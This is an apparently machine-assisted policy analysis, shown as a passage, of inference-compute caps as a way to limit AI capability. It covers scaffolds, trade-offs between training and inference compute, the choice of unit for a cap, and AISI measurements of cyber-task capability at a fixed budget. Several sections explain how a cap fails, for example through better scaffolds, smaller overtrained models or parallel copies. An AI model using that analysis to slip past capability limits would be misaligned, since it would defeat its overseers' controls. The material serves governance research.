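| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra-high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so the model does not have to work out the same things again. The adapted set-up used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that both set-ups solved.

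ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it gives a fair comparison between companies, and the adapted one because it comes closer to what a customer could get from the model. A cap has to hold against the adapted set-up. An evaluator who used only the standard one would have put GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% for about $26,000, when the adapted one reached 98.6% for $17,000.

Scaffolds can also help a cheap model a lot. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode off on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

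The model solved 15.5% of the puzzles when it answered directly and 30.0% when it reasoned step by step. In the first scaffold, five copies of the model looked for patterns independently, then another copy wrote programs to carry out the rule and tested them on the example pairs. This scaffold solved 57.5% at $0.25 per puzzle. A second scaffold, which could start new copies to look for patterns when a program failed, solved 67.25% at $0.62 per puzzle.

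These budgets were not equal either. The second scaffold cost about two and a half times as much as the first, and both made many more calls than answering directly requires. The 52-point gain therefore reflects both a better strategy and more compute. The starting score was also unusually low, with reasoning switched off.

When Moghe and Chin had the first scaffold write several programs and keep the ones that did best on the example pairs, it scored about 95% of what a perfect checker would have scored with the same programs. Writing more programs added little, because the difficulty was generating good ideas about the puzzle's rule. In the competition mathematics results, by contrast, the models often produced a right answer that the system failed to choose. ARC's example pairs already serve as a checker, so a better strategy has to improve the candidate programs.

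### How far a measured score falls short

The best strategy under a cap would score at least as high as any strategy tested under the same cap, provided that the test gave the model no help that a user would lack, such as being told when an answer is right. The table gives estimates of how much higher the best strategy tested scored than a more ordinary one. Most comparisons use equal budgets, but in the last row the better strategy used a smaller one.

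| Kind of task | Size of the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Short questions that link several facts | About 0, since a single chain was already best or tied |
| Web research | About 2, from showing the agent its budget |
| Research mathematics and software work | 3 to 6, from splitting a very large budget into ten runs |
| Competition mathematics | 8 to 16, between practical ways of choosing an answer and a perfect checker |
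| Expert questions without tools | About 19, if the user can recognise a right answer |
| Medical conversations | Up to 28, part of it probably grading noise |
| Unfamiliar games | About 37, from a better scaffold |

Each figure is a minimum, because no study tried every strategy. The software figure is probably the least reliable, since it covers only splitting. In *ISO-Bench*, two scaffolds for the same model differed by 53 points on one codebase, although their budgets were not matched.

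A tenfold safety margin, as in the earlier example, covers some of these gaps. In the data from McFadyen and colleagues, a tenfold increase in tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath and 9.2 on TerminalBench, so splitting helps about as much as using roughly 1.7 times the tokens on FrontierMath and 5 times on TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a tenfold increase added only 6.3 points, so the 19-point gain from splitting would correspond to about a thousand times the tokens, far more than any practical margin.

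On the games, no margin added to the budget would have shown what the model could do, because the standard set-up never scored above 62.7%, even though it cost more than the adapted one at every effort level.

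## Trading training compute for inference compute

A better-trained model can also do more with a fixed inference budget. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude), so a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 27 times as much inference compute to catch up. The original essay at Forethought gives a range of 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, so the model could need anywhere from 10 to 100 times as much.

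Training compute can substitute for inference compute because both can raise the chance of a right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and ten times more training compute would raise that to 10%. If someone can recognise the right answer, ten attempts by the weaker model succeed about as often as one by the stronger model (9.6% against 10%). The developer does the training once, while the user runs the extra attempts on every task, so a per-task cap on inference compute limits only the attempts.

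### Board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade between training and inference compute in Hex, a game small enough to study on a few graphics cards. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, which combines self-play and search much as AlphaGo Zero did. Jones then had the networks trained for the 9×9 board play matches with different search sizes, from 1 position to 512.

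With ten times more training compute, a network needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could be traded for the other at a nearly equal rate. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

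Hex may also reward something close to repeated guessing. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. It would also win about two-thirds of the time if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones considers the match a possible coincidence.

### Language models

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the estimate in 2023 to five techniques, including repeated sampling, chain of thought and pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut compute by a factor of around 10. Cutting training compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute. For example, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a system could match AlphaCode with a tenth of its training compute by using about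 30 times more inference compute.

They expected the trade to extend much further on tasks where answers are easy to check and failures do no harm, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. On these tasks, a million times more inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. The range is shorter on other tasks, and Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts it at "often a few orders of magnitude", with diminishing returns beyond that.

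Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested using inference compute in place of training compute. They further trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers, and trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. On 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, they compared this system with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once.

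To make the comparison fair, they gave both systems the same total compute, counting training as well as use. The larger model costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token to run. The smaller one can put everything it saves into inference, which multiplies its inference compute by

k = M + 3 × (M − 1) × (P / I)

Here P is the number of tokens in the training data and I is the number of tokens the model will generate in use. The 3 appears because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. With M at 14, the formula gives these allowances for the three cases they studied:

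| Tokens generated in use per training token | Extra inference allowed to the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

The smaller model usually did better on easy and medium questions, while the larger model usually did better on harder questions or when the developer expected heavy use. None of the search methods made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions, even with 256 attempts.

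That last result follows partly from how Snell and colleagues defined difficulty. They drew 2,048 answers per question from the smaller model and sorted the questions by how often it was right, so the hardest group contains the questions it almost never solved. The comparison also favored the smaller model, which had special training for MATH. The larger model got no extra inference compute, and the comparison left out the compute used to estimate difficulty.

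A per-task cap most closely resembles the last row of the table. The cap doesn't count training compute, so if it limits arithmetic operations, the smaller model can generate about 14 answers for each one from the larger model. Extra inference helped least in this case.

Later work found the same dependence on difficulty. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a scorer picks the best of many candidate answers. In this model, drawing more candidates beats adding training data when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage fades as the task gets harder. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, agrees that adding inference is often the more efficient option for tasks that a model can solve that way at all.

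### What public benchmark results show

The most recent estimate of the exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from Ruiloba Portilla, who analysed public results in August 2026 during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The analysis groups models by estimated training compute and their runs by tokens used, then averages the ten best scores in each combination. It is also the source of the earlier finding that models with more training score higher at any token budget.

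To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the group of models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and the group trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the post reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. Both figures fit Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and 14 is close to Jones's 15.

The token counts are totals for the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. If each model answered each question once, that is about 8,100 tokens per question for the first group and 560 for the second.

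The exact factor is uncertain. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so most of those values are estimates, and dividing the data into so many groups leaves few data points in each. Models with more training compute are probably also newer on average, and if so, some of the gap comes from better methods. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the gap between two neighbouring groups was about tenfold.

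Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids some of these problems, because OpenAI released both models on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, and it scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. Which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer support, the smaller model gained more.

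Each of these slopes is based on only two effort settings, so the ratios are rough. Still, the larger model's advantage was generally bigger on harder benchmarks, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' result. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model could already solve the easier problems.

The two models also need similar amounts of arithmetic per token. Each uses only some of its parameters for any one token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger one. A token from the larger model therefore takes about 1.4 times as much arithmetic, despite the ninefold difference in training compute. A cap on arithmetic would give the smaller model little advantage.

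### Training a model to fit the budget

A developer who knows the inference budget in advance can train a model to suit it. The usual guide to training, a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter and assumes that the model will answer each question once.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how training and inference compute trade off when users sample many answers. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and drawing k samples takes about 2 × N × k operations per token of output. If both budgets stay fixed, halving N allows twice as much training data and twice as many samples.

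One study fitted the trade-off between training and inference compute to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than Chinchilla recommends. In a direct test with equal budgets, a 37-million-parameter model solved 57.9% of a set of simple arithmetic reasoning problems, compared with 18.4% for the best conventional choice, a 901-million-parameter model. By the study's formulas, the small model had trained on about 115 billion tokens and could make 27 attempts, while the large one had trained on fewer than 5 billion and could make one.

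The smaller models did better on all eight tasks, though both the smaller and larger models nearly always failed on some of them. On a set of school science questions, the smaller models scored 0.14% and the larger ones 0.07%. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks.

All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones. A question also counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could respond to a cap, so a cap chosen by testing today's models may limit capabilities less once developers train models to work within it.

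Developers already have a commercial reason to train smaller models on more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size.

### Larger models on longer problems

More training does not always reduce the number of tokens a model uses. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The models added up lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, and picked out the item at a given position in a list. The inputs ranged from 2 to 500 items,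 with 100 examples of each size.

For each model, the chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as the input grew:

p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × exp(−n / ν)

Here n is the number of items, p0 is the chance of success on a hypothetical input of size zero, and p∞ is the level the curve approaches for very long inputs. A larger ν means that the model's success rate falls more slowly as inputs get longer. On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

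On most tasks, the larger models' correct solutions were about as long as the smaller models', though length grew with the size of the input. Laber and colleagues suggest that solving such a problem may require a certain number of operations, as in the earlier proofs about minimum reasoning length. Another possibility is that training rewards correct answers and not short ones.

Their formula can show what the smallest model would need to match the largest by trying repeatedly. The table uses their fitted values of ν for addition and assumes that p0 is 100%, p∞ is zero, attempts are independent, and something can recognise the correct sum. The last column uses the finding that both models write solutions of similar length, and assumes that compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters.

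| Numbers to add | 1.5B model, one attempt | 70B model, one attempt | Attempts the 1.5B model needs to match | Compute for those attempts, relative to one 70B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | about 1,700 | 36 times |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | about 50,000 | about 1,100 times |

The small model uses less compute on short lists but is impractical on long ones. The smallest percentages are extrapolations, because 100 examples are too few to measure a chance of 0.001%. Still, the calculation shows how, for the same pair of models, inference compute can be a good substitute for training compute on easy problems and a poor one on hard problems, much as Snell and colleagues found on MATH.

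The token savings on GPQA-Diamond may not appear on other tasks. A better-trained model may know a shortcut to a science question, but to add a long list of numbers, a model has to go through all of them. On such tasks, a token cap limits how long a list any model can add, and a larger model mainly makes fewer mistakes within that limit. Laber and colleagues tested only one family of models, whose members start from different base models, so the pattern may differ in other families.

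### One cap, two models

Suppose someone caps inference at 200,000 tokens for all of GPQA-Diamond, or about 1,000 per question, to keep models below 70%. The models trained with about 10^24 FLOP need eight times the cap to reach 70%, so it stops them. The models trained with about 10^25 FLOP need only 111,300 tokens, so they reach 70% despite the cap.

An evaluator who tested only the 10^24 group and left a tenfold safety margin would have set the cap at 160,000 tokens, which is still enough for the other group. Stopping both groups would require a cap below 111,300 tokens, and models with even more training would require a lower one.

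The cap limits capability only if the model is also limited. If a rule allowed only models trained with about 10^24 FLOP, the 200,000-token cap would hold for the models in this data. A stricter rule could name the models that evaluators have tested, which would also cover smaller models that a developer has trained for longer.

Training compute cannot keep replacing inference compute at this rate indefinitely. If another tenfold increase in training compute cut token use by another factor of 14, the next group would need only about 40 tokens per question, barely enough to give an answer and a reason. Jones's networks reached the same kind of limit when they had no search left to remove. GPQA-Diamond is also nearly saturated, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 96.3%, so a 70% threshold gives little information about what the best current models can do under a cap.

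### The level that inference cannot pass

Extra inference compute also eventually stops making up for missing training compute. Jones found that as the search grew, each network's playing strength rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores in the public benchmark data also level off past a certain number of tokens, in every release period examined.

On a plot of training compute against inference tokens, the combinations that reach a given score form a rough L. Near the bend, a developer can use more of one kind of compute to make up for less of the other. Along each arm, one kind is so low that adding more of the other no longer helps. If a model's score levels off at 60% as it reasons longer, raising the inference cap will not get it to 70%.

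*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a recent example, using puzzles graded by difficulty. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 51.4% of the puzzles at the "Human normal" level, but its accuracy fell sharply at "Human hard" even though it used more tokens. Qwen3 235B fell from 21.0% to zero between the same levels. No model solved many of the hardest puzzles, even with a large token budget.

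The tiny success rates in the addition example show one reason for such plateaus. Missing facts and misread images, discussed earlier, are others.

If a model's scores plateau below the dangerous level, the plateau limits the model even if the inference cap fails. But more training raises the plateau, so this protection lasts only as long as the model stays the same. The public data are too sparse to show how training changes the number of tokens at which scores plateau.

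Some plateaus occur because the test limits how high performance can go, so they don't show that the model has reached the limit of its ability. A Hex network that already plays perfectly cannot improve with more search, and a score near 100% can barely rise.

Ruiloba Portilla's post analyzes single benchmark runs and leaves repeated sampling with a filter for further study. That omission matters most for tasks whose results are easy to check, where Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference compute to keep replacing training compute over a millionfold increase in inference. It is often easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer system has succeeded, so a plateau in single runs is weak evidence that a smaller model could not break in with many more attempts.

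## Measuring the budget in tokens, arithmetic, time or money

Most experiments on inference compute count tokens, because the software reports them for every request. But a regulator might limit arithmetic operations, a testing team might allow four hours per task, and a company might set a limit in dollars. These units have no fixed conversion rate, so a tight cap on one can still allow a lot of another.

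A good unit for a cap would track how much computation a system does, and someone outside the company running the model could measure it. It would mean the same thing for different models and from one year to the next, and it would count the extra compute used by running many copies at once. Tokens, arithmetic, time and money each fail at least one of these requirements.

### Tokens

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that token prices partly reflect how much work each kind of token takes. Output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time. Providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens as output. Fresh input costs less because the model can process a whole prompt at once. Cached input costs the least because the provider reuses stored results from processing it earlier. An output token can cost dozens of times as much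 as a cached one.

Which tokens a cap counts matters most for agents, which reread their history at every step. Suppose that at each of 50 steps an agent rereads everything so far, writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 tokens back from a tool. By the end it has written 25,000 tokens and read about 2.45 million, counting every rereading. A cap of 100,000 output tokens would allow the whole run, while a cap of 100,000 input and output tokens combined would stop it after ten steps.

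Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software tasks and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Most of the difference came from input tokens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, rereading cached input accounted for the largest share of both tokens and cost, despite its low price per token.

Published budgets don't always specify which tokens they include. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. Output and total tokens are nearly equal for a single answer to a short question, but they differ about a hundredfold for the agent in the example.

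The amount of text in a token varies because each developer's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, works differently. *How Long is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on the same texts. The most and least compact differed by about 20% to 50% on most kinds of text, and by 100% on numbers and emojis. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" took between four and nine tokens, depending on the model.

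The tokenizer can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic kept the same price per token when it replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, but the newer model splits the same text into more tokens, so the software developer Simon Willison expected it to cost around 40% more. At that ratio, a cap of 100,000 tokens on the new model would hold only as much text as about 71,000 tokens on the old one.

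Token counts handle parallel copies well if the cap adds up all the runs on a task, because a thousand copies then use up the allowance a thousand times as fast. Outsiders still have to trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens, though Sun and colleagues argue that providers should make the charges for them verifiable.

The biggest weakness of a token budget is that it ignores the size of the model, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a large model far more computation than a small one.

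### Arithmetic

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic behind each token:

FLOP per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The rule includes a factor of 2 because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. It counts only the parameters that the model uses for that token. The table applies the rule to OpenAI's two open models.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
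|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| FLOP per token | 7.2 billion | 10.2 billion |
| FLOP for 64,000 tokens | 4.6 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^14 |

Under a cap of 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP, the larger model could write 64,000 tokens and the smaller one about 90,000. The larger model does about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, but someone who mistakenly used total parameters (117 billion and 21 billion) would calculate 5.6 times as much.

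An outsider can do this calculation only if the developer publishes the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely do. The alternative is to measure computation on the hardware. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* propose that whoever controls the chips should report their total computation to a government agency, and that large clusters should need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Under the proposal, software updates would do part of this on existing chips, but a robust version would need new hardware.

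The rule also leaves out attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier text. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, give a fuller count for a single run:

FLOP = 2 × P × L + r × D × L × (2 × Q + L)

Here P is the number of active parameters, L is the number of tokens written and Q is the length of the prompt. D is the amount of data the model stores for each token, and r is a constant that depends on the model's design. Doubling L doubles the arithmetic for the parameters but quadruples the part of the attention arithmetic that depends on L × L.

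### Why counting arithmetic can mislead

Even the fuller formula counts only arithmetic, but a chip running a language model often spends most of its time reading data from memory. *Kinetics* compares two models at a text length of 32,000 tokens, where Qwen3-0.6B has 3.5 gigabytes of stored results and Qwen3-32B has 8. For the next token, the larger model does about 53 times as much arithmetic with its parameters but reads only about 2.3 times as much stored data. A FLOP count therefore makes the small model look much less demanding to run than it is.

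Sadhukhan and colleagues propose a unit that includes both costs, called equivalent FLOP:

equivalent FLOP = arithmetic + I × memory reads

I is the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to read one value. In these units, attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the work on the parameters once a model writes more than about 4,000 tokens.

The unit also affects which model is best for a given budget. Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024. When they measured budgets in FLOP, each model size was best over some range. When they used equivalent FLOP, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%, and the smallest model was best only where accuracy was negligible.

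They calculated these costs from the specifications of one Nvidia chip, and in another model family it was worth scaling up to about 7 billion parameters, instead of 14 billion, before adding more inference. Still, their result is a reason to be careful with FLOP comparisons that favour small models making many attempts, including some in the previous section.

Reading memory takes so long that chips may hardly use their arithmetic capacity. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short texts:

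time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the number of requests the chip processes together. B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the number of operations it can do per second.

Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, and runs a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. Reading the parameters takes about 5.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token of one request takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. If the chip handles about 330 requests together, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the chip produces 330 times as many tokens in the same time.

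A chip's advertised speed is also becoming a worse guide to its actual performance. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while the speed of reading memory grew only 1.6-fold. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 240-fold in a decade and memory speed about 10-fold. A review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), calls memory the defining constraint on running these models.

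### How many tokens 10^20 FLOP per second allows

These assumptions matter for Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Suppose a large model has 500 billion active parameters. Each token then takes 2 × 500 billion = 10^12 FLOP, so writing 100 million tokens takes 10^20 FLOP, or one second at the limit. The largest budget in the simulated network attacks described earlier was also 100 million tokens, although much of it probably went to rereading cached text.

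The model's size is a guess. The calculation also assumes that the model generates every token itself, that attention adds little arithmetic, and that the hardware runs at full speed. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the answer.

| Assumption | Tokens per second at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 500 billion active parameters, as above | 100 million |
| Attention doubles the arithmetic per token | 50 million |
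| The limit counts the cluster's peak speed, but the model uses a tenth of it | 10 million |
| 5.1 billion active parameters, as in gpt-oss-120b | 9.8 billion |

No single copy could write 100 million tokens per second, because each token depends on the one before. Erdil cites a service that ran Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model, at about 150 tokens per second in 2024. At that speed, reaching 100 million would take about 670,000 copies. A limit of this size therefore restricts how many copies can run together, but has almost no effect on one chain of reasoning.

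### Time

A time limit is easy to measure, but the amount of computation it allows depends on the hardware and the number of copies running. At 150 tokens per second, one copy of Llama 3 70B generates 540,000 tokens in an hour, and a thousand copies generate 540 million. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model that ran at about 400 tokens per second, generates 1.44 million per copy. Faster chips increase these totals under the same limit.

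A user can also pay for more speed on the same type of chip. Providers usually keep the cost per token low by processing many requests together and running each copy of the model on a modest number of chips. Spreading a copy over more chips makes it faster, until the extra communication takes more time than the added chips save. In Erdil's simplified model, the fastest arrangement uses about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest.

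This limit on speed is the best argument for measuring the budget in time. Running a thousand copies of a model cannot shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one. At 150 tokens per second, a one-hour limit rules out any single chain longer than 540,000 tokens, however much the user spends. A time limit restricts tasks that need a minimum number of sequential steps, although the restriction loosens as hardware gets faster.

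Time overstates the compute that agents use, because they often wait for tools. A ten-minute software test uses ten minutes of a time budget but almost no inference compute.

The cost of waiting can also change which model is the best choice. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models on difficult mathematics questions, assigning a dollar cost to mistakes and to waiting. If waiting costs up to $5 a minute, reasoning models are generally the better choice once a mistake costs more than $10. If waiting costs $10 a minute, they are better only once a mistake costs more than $100. A user whose mistakes cost $50 each would therefore do better to switch to a model that doesn't reason if the cost of waiting rose from $5 to $10 a minute.

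Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, valuing a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. The user's waiting time made up more than 80% of the total at every setting. Starting at low effort and escalating after a failure was 4.8% cheaper than always using extra-high effort when they counted only the bill, and 19.5% cheaper when they also counted waiting.

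### Money

A bill is easy for a customer to check, and it totals usage across every copy of the model. It can also include costs that aren't counted in tokens, arithmetic or time. METR recommends that a measure of spending include everything a task uses, such as the cost of running an experiment, and notes that comparing an agent with a person requires a common unit like dollars.

However, a price depends on business decisions as well as computation. Erdil estimated that companies serving two Llama 3 models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Outsiders can make this estimate for open models because they know the models' sizes, but margins on closed models are harder to work out.

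A model with few users may also cost more per token than a popular model of the same size, because its requests are served in smaller batches. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calculates that doubling the batch halves the cost per token as long as memory is the bottleneck, because one pass through the chip's memory serves every request in the batch. A discount on cached input also lets an agent reread more text for the same money.

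Competition can change prices quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The computation needed for each token cannot have changed nearly as much. Since the price of a given level of performance tends to fall every year, a cap of $10 per task gets looser over time unless someone keeps lowering it.

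A dollar cap also works badly for people who run open models on their own chips, because they pay for hardware and electricity and get no bill for each task.

### Four models in three different orders

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. The table shows four of the models. The listed price is the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens.

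| Model | Listed price | Reasoning tokens used, millions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24.2 | $768 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34.1 | $527 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | 91.6 | $290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 208.7 | $643 |

Claude Opus 4.6 used the fewest reasoning tokens but cost the most. Kimi K2.5 used almost four times as many tokens as Opus and cost less than half as much. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest listed price of the four, but it used so many tokens that it cost more than GPT-5.2.

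The cap's unit would determine which of these models it stops. A cap of 50 million reasoning tokens across all the tasks would let Opus and GPT-5.2 finish, but not Kimi or Gemini. A cap of $600 would instead let Kimi and GPT-5.2 finish, but not Opus or Gemini.

The table compares only what the models used, so it can't show which model would score highest under either limit. The pattern is common. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of models on individual sets of tasks, and in 21.8% of these comparisons the model with the lower listed price cost more. In a revised version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, with twelve sets of tasks, the share was 32%.

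Hidden reasoning causes most of these reversals. On one AIME problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used about 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini more than 11,000. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without reasoning tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%. The number of reasoning tokens a model uses on the same question can also vary up to 9.7-fold between runs, so it is hard to predict what a single question will cost.

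### Choosing a unit

| | Tokens | Arithmetic | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the computation | Roughly, within one model | Yes, but misses memory reads | Only for known hardware and copies | Loosely |
| An outsider can measure it | Only by trusting the provider's count | Only with model details or chip records | Yes | Customers can, from the bill |
| Comparable between models | No | Mostly | No | For cost, but not for compute |
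| Counts extra copies | Yes, if the cap adds up all runs | Yes, if the cap adds up all runs | No | Yes, if the cap adds up all runs |
| Keeps its meaning over time | Until the model or tokenizer changes | Yes | No, because hardware gets faster | No, because prices change |

Tokens are a suitable unit for a cap on one named model. The software can count them exactly and stop a run at the limit, and evaluators can test the model at the same limit. The cap should specify whether it counts text the model rereads, because for an agent this can change the effective limit a hundredfold.

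Arithmetic is the best measure for a law that covers many companies' models. A FLOP means much the same thing whoever runs the model, and a developer cannot loosen the limit by changing its tokenizer or its prices. The law would need reliable data from developers or from the chips, and it should measure the operations a system performs instead of the peak speed of its hardware.

Time is a useful measure when people need to keep up with what a system does, or when a task depends on a long chain of steps. A team that reviews an agent's work every hour cares how much the agent can do in that hour, so a time limit also has to fix the number of copies and the speed of each one. Otherwise, the agent could do a thousand hours of work between reviews.

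Money is the natural unit for estimating who could afford to misuse a model. If a model needs 20 million tokens to carry out an attack, whether those tokens cost $50 or $50,000 is a better guide to who might try it than the token count. Evaluators who publish a cost estimate should also publish the token count, the prices and the date, so that others can recalculate it when prices change.

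## How fast the same budget buys more

A cap of 2.5 million tokens becomes less restrictive as models improve, because better models do more with the same number of tokens. The best measurements of how quickly this happens come from AISI, which has tested successive models on the same kind of hacking task with that limit.

### Cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on a set of cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

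In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The growth over a year is then

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

A year later, a cap that had kept the best model to half-hour tasks would allow tasks of about three hours. If the trend held for two years, the same cap would allow tasks of about 17 hours.

This result is sensitive to the doubling time, and estimates differ. In November 2025, AISI estimated it at 8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months since 2024, based on a 50% success rate. AISI also calculated a doubling time for software tasks from METR's data.

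| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

METR gives models enough tokens to reach a plateau, so the trend in the last row reflects both better models and larger useful budgets, rather than gains at a fixed budget. AISI's February figure doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since leaving one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

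Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February estimate predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The test had also become too easy to measure them well. It has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

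### How far the cap would have to fall

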